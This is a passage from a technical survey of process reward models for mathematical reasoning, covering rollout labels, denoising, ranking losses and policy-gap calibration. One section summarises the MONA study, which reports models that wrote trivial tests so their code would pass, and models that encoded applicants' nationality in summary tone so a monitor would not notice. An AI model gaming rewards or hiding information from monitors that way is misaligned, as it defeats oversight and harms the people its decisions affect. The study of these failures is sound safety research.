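Generating completions at every step takes most of the method's compute. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduce this compute with an algorithm called OmegaPRM. It searches for the first bad step in a wrong solution, because Lightman and colleagues had found that labels up to that step were enough for training.

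The algorithm starts at the midpoint. If any completion from there succeeds, it treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. Otherwise, it searches the first half. In the team's illustration, a quarter of the completions succeed after step 4, half after step 6 and none after step 7, so step 7 is the first error. With eight completions per check, this search takes 24 completions, compared with 56 for checking all seven prefixes. The number of checks grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

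The search is valid if every prefix before the first error has at least one successful completion and every prefix after it has none. Luo and colleagues state this as an assumption of no false positives or negatives, but it can fail in practice. A strong completer may repair the error and succeed, which sends the search past the error. A weak completer may fail from a correct prefix. If its chance of success there is 0.10, all eight completions fail 43% of the time. The search then looks for an error in the first half, where there is none, and never checks the second half again. Checking every step would at least reveal any later success that contradicts the estimate of zero.

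To make both failures rarer, the team sampled 32 solutions to each training question and discarded the questions that the model always or never answered correctly. They acknowledge that some noise remains.

The algorithm also reduces computation by reusing completions. Every check produces new solutions that share a prefix, and the algorithm stores them in a tree and searches each wrong one for its first error. It first searches short wrong solutions that branch from prefixes with a high success rate, because these contain mistakes the model usually avoids. The paper writes the score for this selection as Q(s, r), but it isn't a Q-value. It affects which prefixes enter the dataset, while the labels still come from new completions and estimate the completer's value.

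With the same compute, Luo and colleagues obtained 15 million labeled examples, compared with 200,000 from checking every step, which they describe as a 75-fold gain in efficiency. But examples from one tree share many of their steps, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated examples. The team kept 1.5 million of the 15 million for training. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) decided against tree search because each action depends on the current state of the tree, which makes the work hard to run in parallel. They report comparable results from plain rollouts.

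With OmegaPRM, the accuracy of an instruction-tuned Gemini Pro model on MATH-500 rose from 51% to 69.4%, but most of the gain came from voting. A plain majority vote over 64 solutions reached 67.2%, and weighting the votes by the verifier's scores added 2.2 points. Verifiers trained on PRM800K and on the Math-Shepherd data reached 67.6% and 67.2%. With Gemma2 27B, the plain vote reached 54.7%, OmegaPRM 58.2%, and the other two verifiers 57.2% and 57.4%. On 500 problems, each of these accuracies has a standard error of about 2 points, so OmegaPRM's lead over the other datasets is not firmly established.

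Unlike the Math-Shepherd team, Luo and colleagues found a large difference between soft and hard labels. On a small test set, a verifier trained on soft labels classified steps as correct or incorrect with 70.1% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for hard labels. The two findings are compatible because classification, unlike ranking, needs a threshold. If the threshold is one half, a perfect verifier for hard labels from eight completions rejects a step only when the completer's chance of reaching the correct answer is below 0.083, whereas a perfect verifier for soft labels rejects it whenever that chance is below 0.5.

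### Reducing sampling error

Researchers often call rollout labels noisy in papers from 2025 and 2026, but they use the word in two senses. Some mean that a soft label differs from the completer's value, which is its true chance of success. Others mean that the label differs from whether the step is correct. Sampling more completions reduces only the first error, because it brings the label closer to the completer's value. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Qwen studied how well that value predicts whether a step is correct.

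One way to reduce sampling error is to sample more completions for some prefixes than for others. The error is greatest when a prefix's value is near one half, so prefixes with values near zero or one need fewer completions. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) uses an adaptive scheme that starts with 6 completions and allows at most 32.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, reuse completions that already exist. They first show that the soft label has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate based only on the completions from its own prefix, so any improvement requires outside information. They take it from the next prefix in the same solution. If s′ is the prefix after one more step, their label for s is

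$$c\,\hat V(s)+(1-c)\,\hat V(s')$$

where the hats mark soft labels and c is a weight between 0 and 1. The value of s is the average value of s′ over the policy's possible next steps, so the mixture still has the right mean.

In the fraction example, the base policy's value before the expansion is 0.22, and estimating it from eight completions gives a variance of 0.0215. Estimates from the next prefix have a higher variance, 0.0498, because they also depend on which expansion the policy wrote. A mixture with c = 0.7 has a variance of 0.0150, about the same as 11 completions from the first prefix. Sun and colleagues find in their own simulation that mixing makes eight completions roughly as good as ten.

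The mean is correct only if the same policy generates the next step and the completions, and the weight doesn't depend on the completions' outcomes. In practice, the team chooses each weight using the estimated values and the verifier's predictions, and assumes that next-step values follow a Gaussian distribution. The labels are therefore only approximately unbiased.

Mixing had a small and uneven effect on answer accuracy. When the team selected among 32 solutions per problem on MATH-500, averaging over three random seeds, mixing raised accuracy from 23.6% to 25.8% with a verifier trained from a DeepSeek model and left it at 29.0% with one trained from a Qwen model. In beam search, it added 0.8 points with the DeepSeek verifier and 1.4 with the Qwen verifier. A fixed weight of 0.9 also gave the DeepSeek verifier 25.8% with 32 solutions, so the more elaborate choice of weights was no better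 at that number, though it was 0.8 points better with 128.

### Making labels agree with step correctness

Ding and colleagues count any mismatch between a step's label and its correctness as noise, even if the completer's success rate is measured perfectly. They used ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first error, and had four open models write eight completions from each step. They then compared the first step with no successful completion to the marked error.

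The labelling errors depended on how often the completer solved the problem from scratch. This rate, called its self-confidence, is its value at the bare problem. When it was low, the completer often failed from correct prefixes, so the labels put the first error too early. With the stronger Qwen models, the labels put the error too late mainly on problems the models usually solved, because the models repaired flawed steps. In these cases the labels were usually off by only a few steps.

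Their method, SCAN, therefore runs completions only for wrong solutions to problems that the completer solves fairly often. Right solutions to such problems become positive examples without any rollouts. In the wrong solutions, steps well before the first zero keep a hard label of 1. The zero itself and the two steps before it get the label

$$\min\left(\frac{\text{soft label}}{\text{completer's success rate on the whole problem}},\,1\right)$$

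This is the value of the prefix divided by the value of the bare problem. If a completer solves the problem 40% of the time from the start and 30% of the time after a step, that step scores 0.75. A completer with rates of 80% and 60% gives the step the same score.

The division removes differences in general ability but not in the ability to recover from a mistake. If the fraction problem began at the line 5x = 2(3x − 7), the slip would get a label of 0.04/0.22, or 0.18, from the base policy and 0.96/0.978, or 0.98, from the strong solver.

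On ProcessBench, the method reduced the share of noisy samples from 56.2% to 19.1% with a Llama completer and from 51.8% to 29.4% with a Qwen completer. ProcessBench is a proxy for the training data, which has no human labels. Some of the reduction comes from leaving out problems on which the completer does badly.

The resulting verifier scored 59.1 on ProcessBench. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy in locating the first error in flawed solutions and accuracy in accepting sound ones. The base model, prompted to act as a judge, scored 19.9, and the paper measures its improvement from that figure. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen verifier scored 28.9 when trained on the Math-Shepherd data and 56.5 when trained on PRM800K. A closer comparison used 100,000 examples with and without denoising, adding judgments from a larger model in both cases. With denoising, the score rose from 52.5 to 60.8,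 and accuracy in choosing among eight solutions rose from 69.0% to 70.3%.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, focus on steps that get high labels because the completer later corrects them. For each successful completion, they ask a language model whether a later step explicitly revises the step being scored. If it does, they count the completion as a failure for that step.

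The label now reflects the probability that a completion reaches the right answer without openly correcting the step. In the fraction example, the strong solver has a 0.96 chance of success after the slip, almost entirely because it checks its work and starts again. The slip's label would therefore fall close to 0, while the correct expansion would keep its 0.98. The label still depends on the completer, which may fail after a correct step or fix a wrong one without comment.

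The team tested the correction on the human-labeled steps of the PRM800K test set. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the completer, agreement between hard labels and human labels rose from 61.0% to 68.2% with a 7-billion-parameter judge and to 71.0% with a 14-billion-parameter judge.

To deal with the remaining errors, Xie and colleagues train a verifier on the corrected labels, replace each label that differs strongly from the verifier's prediction with that prediction, and train again. They do this three times, lowering the threshold for replacement each time. The procedure assumes that a strong disagreement more often means a bad label than a bad prediction. If the verifier makes a systematic mistake, the new labels will repeat it.

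The table shows each verifier's scores on ProcessBench and its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks when choosing among eight solutions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

| Selection method | ProcessBench score | Accuracy, best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, plain hard labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| Verifier, self-corrections counted as failures | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| Verifier, repeated relabeling as well | 57.4 | 75.9% |
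| Majority vote | – | 75.8% |

The verifier trained on plain hard labels chose the right answer less often than the model did in a single most-likely attempt, which was right 72.7% of the time. Denoising fixed that, but the final verifier only matched the majority vote at choosing answers, even though its score for locating errors had nearly doubled. For solutions from the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, it remained behind the vote, at 65.4% compared with 66.3%.

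## The Qwen study of success chances and step correctness

Methods that denoise rollout labels try to infer whether a step is correct from a completer's success rate. Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, used this approach on a large scale and came to doubt it. They collected about 500,000 problems with known answers, sampled six to eight solutions to each, and ran eight completions from every step. Neither a verifier trained on the hard labels nor one trained on the soft labels chose answers better than a majority vote. Both scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, well below a verifier trained on the smaller, human-labeled PRM800K dataset.

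### Rollouts, a language model and people as sources of labels

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from the same team, collects solutions by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest wrong step in each solution or declared that it had none. Wrong steps included miscalculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications. Each solution had at most five annotators, and three had to agree. The team discarded the roughly 30% of solutions that failed its checks, mostly because too few annotators agreed. The discarded solutions may include many of the hardest cases.

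Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter verifiers on labels from different sources to find out whether the labels were at fault. One source was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general language model that read solutions paragraph by paragraph and stopped at the first error. The table gives each verifier's accuracy when choosing among eight solutions, averaged over seven benchmarks, and its ProcessBench score.

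| Source of step labels | Training samples | Accuracy, best of eight | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

On the Qwen data, rollout labels gave the best answer selection, while human labels were clearly best for finding errors. The differences in answer selection are small, and a majority vote, at 66.2%, beat all four verifiers. The fairest comparison is between the two middle rows, which use the same solutions with different labels. The human labels come from a different set of solutions, so the source of the labels may not explain all of their advantage in finding errors.

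The gap on ProcessBench also depends on difficulty. On GSM8K, the verifier trained on Qwen's rollout labels scored 74.0, the best of the four. On OlympiadBench it scored 19.4, compared with 39.4 for the verifier trained on the judge's labels and 50.7 for the one trained on human labels, even though the human labels cover only MATH problems. The verifier trained on rollout labels accepted 41.3% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions, while the one trained on the judge's labels accepted 97.1%.

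### Recovery from wrong steps and failure after right ones

Zhang and colleagues argue that a process reward model should assess the current step, which is already correct or incorrect when it is written. Training on rollouts instead produces a value model, which can score an incorrect step high or a correct step low.

A completer can recover from a wrong step. One ProcessBench problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208° but then applies cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, to get cos 28°. A completer that continues from there may check the signs, find that cos 208° is negative and cos 28° is positive, and go back to reach the right answer, 152°. If three of eight completions do this (an invented figure), the wrong step gets a soft label of 0.375 and a hard label of 1.

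A completer can also fail after a correct step. In OpenAI's trigonometry problem, the correct remark that 100° is not a special angle presumably leaves the chance of success near 0.1%. About 99% of the time, all eight completions will then fail and the correct step will be labeled 0.

The low acceptance rate for sound OlympiadBench solutions fits the trigonometry example. Completers often fail on such problems regardless of the prefix, so a verifier trained on their results learns to reject correct work. The verifier trained on the Math-Shepherd data erred in the other direction, accepting 93.8% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions but locating only 7.4% of the errors. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the training problems and the completer as well as on the use of rollouts.

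### The consensus filter

To fix this, the team kept a solution for training only if the rollouts and the language model judge placed the first error at the same step. In the cosine example, the judge should flag the false identity and the rollouts should not, so the filter would drop the solution. It would also drop the trigonometry solution if the judge approved the opening remark and all the completions failed. In most of the remaining solutions, the chance of success and the correctness of the steps agree.

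The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 samples. A verifier trained on this subset located errors much better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Its accuracy in choosing answers barely changed.

The team then applied the filter to 3 million samples, leaving 1.5 million. Hard and soft labels had performed about equally well before filtering, but afterwards hard labels were clearly better on both tests. The verifier got worse when more of the eight completions had to succeed for a step to count as correct. With a threshold of one half, for example, a sound step from which the completer succeeds 30% of the time would usually count as wrong. A hard label is closer to a correctness label because it records only whether the completer succeeds at all.

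The released 7-billion-parameter verifier, trained on filtered hard labels, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, slightly ahead of the majority vote. A 72-billion-parameter version reached 78.3 and 69.3%. An outcome verifier of that size chose answers almost as well (68.9%) but scored only 38.9 on ProcessBench. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model that the team prompted to find the error, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench.

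In a comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), Qwen's verifier still had the best overall ProcessBench result, although the paper's own method did better on the MATH part.

But a verifier can do well on ProcessBench and still accept many wrong steps. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that Qwen's 7-billion-parameter verifier accepted 95% of the correct steps in PRMBench, another benchmark with step labels, but rejected only 31% of the incorrect ones. They attribute this bias to training sets in which most steps are correct. In PRM800K, one such set, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are. Qwen's verifier was trained on other data, so this explains its bias only if that data is similarly skewed.

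Such approvals limit what best-of-N selection can achieve. Suppose a share p of the sampled solutions is sound, and a verifier accepts all of these along with a fraction α of the flawed ones. Agrawal and colleagues show that as the number of samples grows, the chance of selecting a sound solution approaches

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\alpha}$$

With p = 0.4 and α = 0.2, the limit is 77%, however many solutions the model writes. If the verifier accepts no flawed solutions, rejecting some sound ones only means that the model has to write more solutions.

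### Why the two tests rank verifiers differently

Best-of-N selection counts a solution as a success if its final answer is right. Zheng and colleagues found errors in the steps of 3.5% of such solutions on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A verifier that rejects solutions with flawed steps also rejects their right answers, so judging steps well may lower its best-of-N accuracy.

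Zhang and colleagues tested verifiers on the ProcessBench solutions that have right answers but wrong steps. Of the 259 such solutions from Omni-MATH, the verifier trained on the Math-Shepherd data located the error in 1.2%, the one trained on PRM800K in 28.2%, and the released 7-billion-parameter verifier in 56.0%. A value function should score these solutions highly at the end because their answers are right.

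The team also found that four openly available step verifiers gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. They conclude that tuning for best-of-N had turned these verifiers into something like outcome verifiers. The pattern may also partly reflect the value function that the verifiers learn from rollout labels, since even a perfect value function reaches its minimum, zero, once a solution ends with a wrong answer.

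The team also tested its objection to multiplying values. Ranking solutions by the last score worked best for its own verifiers trained on rollouts, while the product or the minimum worked better for those trained on labels from people or the judge. The last score had no such advantage with the released Math-Shepherd verifier, which was also trained on rollouts. It gave 64.1%, compared with 64.2% for the product and 64.5% for the minimum.

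In an appendix, the Qwen team suggests that value models may be better suited to guiding a search, much as Yu and colleagues had argued.

### Correctness labels as an ordering of Q-values

Before the Qwen study appeared, *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2024) proposed a way to connect values and correctness. It argues that correctness labels show the order of the Q-values within a solution, provided a near-optimal policy writes the continuations. Its method, PQM, trains a verifier to reproduce this order.

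They assume that after a correct prefix, the policy is much more likely to write a correct step than a wrong one, and that it is more likely to reach the right answer from a correct prefix than from a wrong one. Suppose it writes a correct next step 90% of the time, and succeeds with probability 0.80 after a correct step and 0.10 after a wrong one. Its value before the step is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.73. A correct step therefore raises the chance of success by 0.07, and a wrong one lowers it by 0.63.

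The same reasoning applies along the whole solution. After each further correct step, the policy has fewer opportunities left to go wrong, so the Q-value rises. After each further wrong step, it has fewer left to recover, so the Q-value falls. If c₁, c₂, …, cₘ are the correct steps in order and w₁, w₂, …, wₖ the wrong ones, the result is

$$Q_{w_k}<\dots<Q_{w_1}\ll V(\text{problem})<Q_{c_1}<\dots<Q_{c_m}$$

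In the extreme case, the policy never makes a mistake after a correct prefix and never recovers after a wrong one. Its chance of success is then 1 after every correct step and 0 after every wrong step, so ordinary correctness labels are this policy's Q-values.

For the ordering to hold, this near-optimal policy must be good at continuing correct work but poor at correcting errors. An optimal policy for the outcome reward would instead repair mistakes whenever it could, so its chance of success would approach 1 after both correct and wrong steps. Models that often correct themselves, as some thinking models do on competition problems, fit the assumption less well.

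The derivation also does not account for differences between correct steps. In Game of 24, for instance, the step "4 − 3 = 1" can be correct but make 24 unreachable, so its Q-value is 0 under any policy and the ordering fails. This is less of a problem in written mathematics, where a solver can ignore a true but useless line and try another route.

Li and Li checked the assumption with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in place of the optimal policy. They took 256 solutions, half correct, and sampled 32 completions from each step. The estimated chance of success was generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones, and it mostly moved in the predicted directions. But they used only the statistics after the fifth step, because the model that helped label the steps was more likely to correct itself earlier. This leaves out cases where the assumption is most likely to fail.

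For training, they express the Q-value as log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If C is the set of correct steps and W the set of wrong ones, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t=0}^{|C|}\log\frac{e^{Q_{c_t}}}{\sum_{q=0}^{t}e^{Q_{c_q}}+\sum_{w\in W}e^{Q_w+\zeta}}$$

c₀ stands for the problem alone, and Li and Li fix its score at 0. The loss is small when each correct step scores higher than the correct steps before it and outscores every wrong step by more than the margin ζ. The loss ignores the order among wrong steps, because all steps after the first error are labeled wrong in the training data without being checked. When Li and Li added that order to the loss, accuracy usually fell.

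Because the bare problem's score is fixed at 0, easy and hard problems both start at the equivalent of a 50% chance of success. The trained scores therefore rank steps within a solution but don't estimate any particular policy's success rate. In one example, a solution to x = √(11 − 2x) + 4 has a sign error in its fourth step. PQM's score, converted to a probability, drops from 0.48 to 0.004 at that step, while the score of a verifier trained on the same data with cross-entropy drops only from 0.85 to 0.63.

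The table shows the accuracy of both kinds of verifier, and of an outcome verifier, in choosing among 128 solutions to each MATH-500 problem.

| Solution writer | Outcome verifier | Cross-entropy step verifier | PQM, ζ = 2 | PQM, ζ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 38.2% | 42.0% | 41.2% | 44.6% |
| MuggleMath-13B | 28.2% | 37.0% | 35.0% | 39.0% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 43.2% | 39.8% | 51.4% | 47.8% |

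PQM's largest gain, 11.6 points on Llama's solutions, is partly due to the poor result of the cross-entropy verifier, whose accuracy had been 43.6% with eight candidates, where PQM led by 4 points. For the other two models, with 128 candidates, PQM led by 2 to 3 points with ζ = 4 and was slightly behind with ζ = 2.

These verifiers learned from Math-Shepherd's hard labels. The experiments therefore show that a ranking loss can make better use of rollout labels, but they don't test whether human judgements of correctness give the order of the Q-values.

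### Scoring a solution by its worst step

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* proposes a different way to learn step correctness, without rollouts or step labels. A solution is sound only if every step is correct, so a wrong final answer should mean that at least one step is wrong. The verifier predicts the probability that each prefix contains an error. During training, a formula combines these probabilities into one prediction for the whole solution, and the loss compares that prediction with whether the final answer is correct.

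In a preliminary experiment, the obvious formula, which takes the highest error probability, turned the model into an outcome verifier. The last prefix contains the entire solution, so the model could predict the outcome from that prefix alone and give every earlier prefix the same uninformative score.

The solution was to take a weighted sum, in which prefixes with higher error probabilities count for more:

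$$\hat p=\sum_t w_t p_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

Here pₜ is the error probability of the prefix ending at step t, and the temperature α controls how much the weights differ. For error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the combined prediction is about 0.80 with α = 0.1 and 0.45 with α = 1, while their plain average is 0.33. Every prefix has some weight, so the early ones now affect the combined prediction too.

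The main experiments use α = 1, so the worst prefix can count for at most 2.7 times as much as the best. This is closer to averaging than the name "weakest link" suggests. The paper proves that the loss leads to the true correctness labels, but only for a small enough α.

The proof also assumes that a correct prefix is not too much more common in wrong solutions than in right ones. Problems like the trigonometry one may violate this assumption, because their correct prefixes appear almost entirely in wrong solutions.

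With the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model and the Math-Shepherd solutions, the method scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 38.1 for PQM and 27.8 for training on Math-Shepherd's hard labels. However, α was chosen by its score on the MATH part of ProcessBench. Averaged over the other three parts, the lead over PQM is only about 1 point, and PQM is ahead on both olympiad-level sets. When choosing among solutions to MATH-500 problems, the method averaged 55.2%, compared with 53.8% for Math-Shepherd's labels and 50.2% for a majority vote.

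Another experiment suggests that labeling solutions by their final answers is a large part of what limits the method. Using PRM800K, the team instead labeled each whole solution by whether people had found an error in it. With α = 0.2, a verifier trained on these labels located errors almost as well as one trained on all the individual step labels. Labels based on final answers treat flawed reasoning as sound whenever the answer is right, which breaks the rule the method relies on.

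### Steps that exploit a faulty grader

So far, the outcome reward has been a reliable check of the final answer. A value-based score is higher for any step that raises the expected outcome reward. If the grader is faulty, that includes steps that make the grader easier to fool.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this problem in *MONA* (2025). In one test, a language model wrote test cases for a programming task, then wrote code that had to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, but nobody checked whether the tests covered the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were correct but very simple, then code that passed them without solving the problem. A judge of correctness could have approved each test, so replacing success rates with correctness labels might not have helped.

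MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, changes what each step earns. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for all the reward that follows it. Under MONA, it gets credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's approval:

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a)=r^{\text{immediate}}(s,a)+r^{\text{approval}}(s,a)$$

The approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the step to be later. It is therefore also a forecast of value, but it is based on the overseer's judgement rather than on observed outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude step feedback generated from the results of the model's actions, which rules out rollout labels. Qwen's consensus filter would not qualify either, because it uses rollouts to decide which labels to keep.

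In the programming experiment, models trained with MONA earned less training reward but did better on held-out, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same supervision, but ordinary training passed the reward for the code back to the step in which the model wrote the tests.

Another experiment used rollouts as the source of approval. A model had to summarize a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan from the summary alone. The team built the data so that using nationality raised the reward. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, which a monitor didn't notice. MONA prevented this. The team then had a frozen copy of a model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval for the summary. The trained model again learned to convey nationality through tone, and the frozen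 model's decisions came to depend on it.

In step-verifier terms, this approval was a rollout estimate of the summary's Q-value under the frozen model. Having a separate model finish the task did not remove the incentive, because the approval still depended on the faulty outcome reward.

MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step, such as code that lists the expected answers to the tests. It can also keep a model from learning good steps that look bad to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which top players at first thought was a blunder and which a model trained with MONA would probably not have learned.

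## Step scores built from one model and used on another

Even with a reliable grader, step scores can mislead when one model wrote the completions used to compute them and another model has to finish the solution. Rollouts take a lot of compute, so researchers often reuse public datasets and released verifiers with models that had no part in the labeling.

### Verifier error and the policy gap

Write μ for the rollout policy, π for the base policy and f(s) for the verifier's score. Qiao and colleagues split the error in f(s), taken as an estimate of the base policy's value, into two parts:

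$$f(s)-V^{\pi}(s)=\underbrace{f(s)-V^{\mu}(s)}_{\text{verifier error}}+\underbrace{V^{\mu}(s)-V^{\pi}(s)}_{\text{policy gap}}$$

The verifier error is the verifier's error in estimating the success rate of its rollout policy, μ. It comes from scarce or noisy labels and imperfect training, so more data from μ can reduce it. The policy gap is the difference between the two policies' true success rates from the same prefix, and more data from μ doesn't change it.

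In the fraction problem, the strong solver succeeds 96% of the time after the slip, and the base policy 4%. If a verifier trained on the strong solver's rollouts gives the slip a score of 0.93, that score overestimates the base policy's success rate by 0.89. This error is the sum of the verifier's error about the strong solver, −0.03, and the gap between the two policies, 0.92. After the correct expansion the gap is 0.58, so subtracting the same constant from every score would not fix the problem.

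The gap can also reverse the ranking of two steps. Suppose a problem has a short solution that requires dividing by a fraction and a longer one that avoids it. A strong model succeeds 95% of the time on the short route and 90% on the long one, while a weak model that is bad at division succeeds 10% of the time on the short route and 50% on the long one (invented figures). A perfect verifier for the strong model would favor the short route, which is the worse choice for the weak model.

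### Experiments with InternVL models

Qiao and colleagues looked for both kinds of error in models that answer questions about images. They built a verifier from InternVL3-8B, an open vision-language model, and trained it on VisualPRM400K, whose step labels come from rollouts by older InternVL2.5 models. They first compared its scores with held-out labels from the same dataset, where there is no policy gap. The errors centered on zero for problems from a source used in training, but were much larger for geometry problems from a source left out of training.

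The target was then the success rate of a small model, InternVL2.5-2B, over 16 completions from each prefix. The scores were now too high on average, even on held-out problems from a training source, and the bias was larger on MathVision, a benchmark outside the training data. The result on the training source is better evidence of a policy gap, because the MathVision result also includes the verifier's errors on unfamiliar problems.

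Their remedy, BayesianPRM, attaches 20 small prediction heads to one shared model. Another network learns from held-out labels how much weight to give each head at a given prefix. The method then multiplies each weight by exp(−r/0.05), where r is that head's score, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. This shifts the weighted average towards the lower scores. If two heads start with equal weights and score 0.9 and 0.7, the final score is about 0.70 instead of 0.80.

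The table gives averages over four visual reasoning benchmarks. The squared error is the mean squared difference between the score and the measured success rate, and the next column includes only overestimates.

| Base policy | Selection method | Squared error | Overestimates only | Accuracy, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | Majority vote | – | – | 54.3% |
| InternVL3-8B | Standard verifier | 0.209 | 0.195 | 55.0% |
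| InternVL3-8B | BayesianPRM | 0.173 | 0.148 | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Majority vote | – | – | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Standard verifier | 0.249 | 0.222 | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | BayesianPRM | 0.221 | 0.165 | 53.1% |

The downward shift depends on how much the heads disagree and uses no information about the base policy, so it does nothing when the heads agree on a score that is too high for that policy. It could make the error worse for a base policy stronger than the rollout policy. It helps here because the standard verifier's errors are nearly all overestimates. That is a little surprising for InternVL3-8B, which is newer than the models that produced the labels and not obviously weaker, so some of the overestimation may be verifier error on unfamiliar benchmarks.

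Another of the team's experiments is more informative about the policy gap. BayesianPRM sets aside a fifth of the training data for the network that weights the heads. When InternVL3-8B itself supplied the rollout labels for that fifth, the squared error fell from 0.173 to 0.123, a larger drop than BayesianPRM had achieved over the standard verifier. But accuracy rose only from 56.5% to 56.8%, because choosing the best of 16 solutions depends on the order of the scores, not their size.

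### One verifier, six models

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, compared one fixed verifier with the success rates of six models. They used the 7-billion-parameter verifier that Zhang and colleagues released at Qwen. The clearest mismatch was at the bare problem, where they used the score to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a chance C of at least one success is

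$$n=\frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

rounded up. With C = 0.99, a model that succeeds 80% of the time needs 3 attempts and one that succeeds 23% of the time needs 18. The verifier's scores led to an average of about one attempt per MATH-500 problem for all six models, whose success rates ranged from 23% to 80%. Its only input was the problem, so it could not give different models different budgets. For the weakest model, Llama-3.2-1B, this cut accuracy to 22.8%, compared with 47.6% when choosing among 64 solutions.

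A budget of one means a score of at least 0.99. Such a score would be reasonable as a judgment of step correctness, since an empty solution contains no mistakes. Qwen had filtered the training labels to make them agree with step correctness, so the overestimation probably comes partly from what the verifier was trained to measure, and not only from which model produced the rollouts it was trained on.

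Park and colleagues also had each model complete its own unfinished solutions. The table gives the mean squared overestimate before and after they recalibrated the verifier. AIME is an American competition for strong high-school students. The R1 models are distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

| Base policy | MATH-500 accuracy, one attempt | Overestimate, before → after | AIME accuracy, one attempt | Overestimate, before → after |
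|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.223 → 0.047 | 0.4% | 0.192 → 0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.177 → 0.099 | 2.7% | 0.223 → 0.035 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.114 → 0.055 | 7.8% | 0.371 → 0.030 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.131 → 0.107 | 9.3% | 0.322 → 0.053 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.106 → 0.058 | 14.1% | 0.402 → 0.034 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.085 → 0.053 | 8.9% | 0.282 → 0.066 |

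Park and colleagues conclude that overestimation is worse for weaker models and harder problems. The MATH-500 results fit the claim about weaker models, but the AIME results do not. On AIME, the overestimate was smallest for Llama-3.2-1B, which solved almost nothing, and largest for R1-Qwen-7B, which solved the most. One possible reason is that each model completed its own prefixes. A very weak model's attempts may contain obvious mistakes that get low scores, while a better model may write plausible steps and still fail. Isolating the policy gap would require all six models to complete the same prefixes.

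To recalibrate the verifier, the team took 500 problems from the MATH training set and measured success rates with rollouts from the model in use. They then replaced the verifier's output layer with one that predicts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate. The table uses the median. They used the 10% quantile to choose sample sizes, to avoid stopping too early. Llama-3.2-1B used 64% of the 64-solution budget and reached 46.2% accuracy. Qwen-2.5-7B used 23% of the budget and reached 83.7%, compared with 85.4% when it used the full budget.

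The very low errors on AIME are less impressive than they look, because predicting nearly zero everywhere would also give low errors for a model that solves 0.4% of the problems. Still, the method reduced error more than standard techniques that apply the same correction curve to every score, as expected if the gap varies between prefixes.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports a related result in search, where the best way to use extra computation depended strongly on the base policy, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem.

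### Training data from several models

The rollout policy may also be several models at once. Suppose model k writes a share wₖ of the training solutions, Pₖ(s) is the probability that it writes the prefix s when given the problem, and Vₖ(s) is its value there. Out of all the solutions, a fraction wₖPₖ(s) come from model k and pass through s, and a share Vₖ(s) of those succeed. If every prefix gets its solution's final outcome as a label, the best prediction is therefore

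$$f^{*}(s)=\frac{\sum_k w_kP_k(s)V_k(s)}{\sum_k w_kP_k(s)}$$

This extends the weighted average described earlier from two models to any number of models. In the fraction problem, suppose the base policy and the strong solver supply the same number of solutions and reach the line 5x = 2(3x − 7) equally often.

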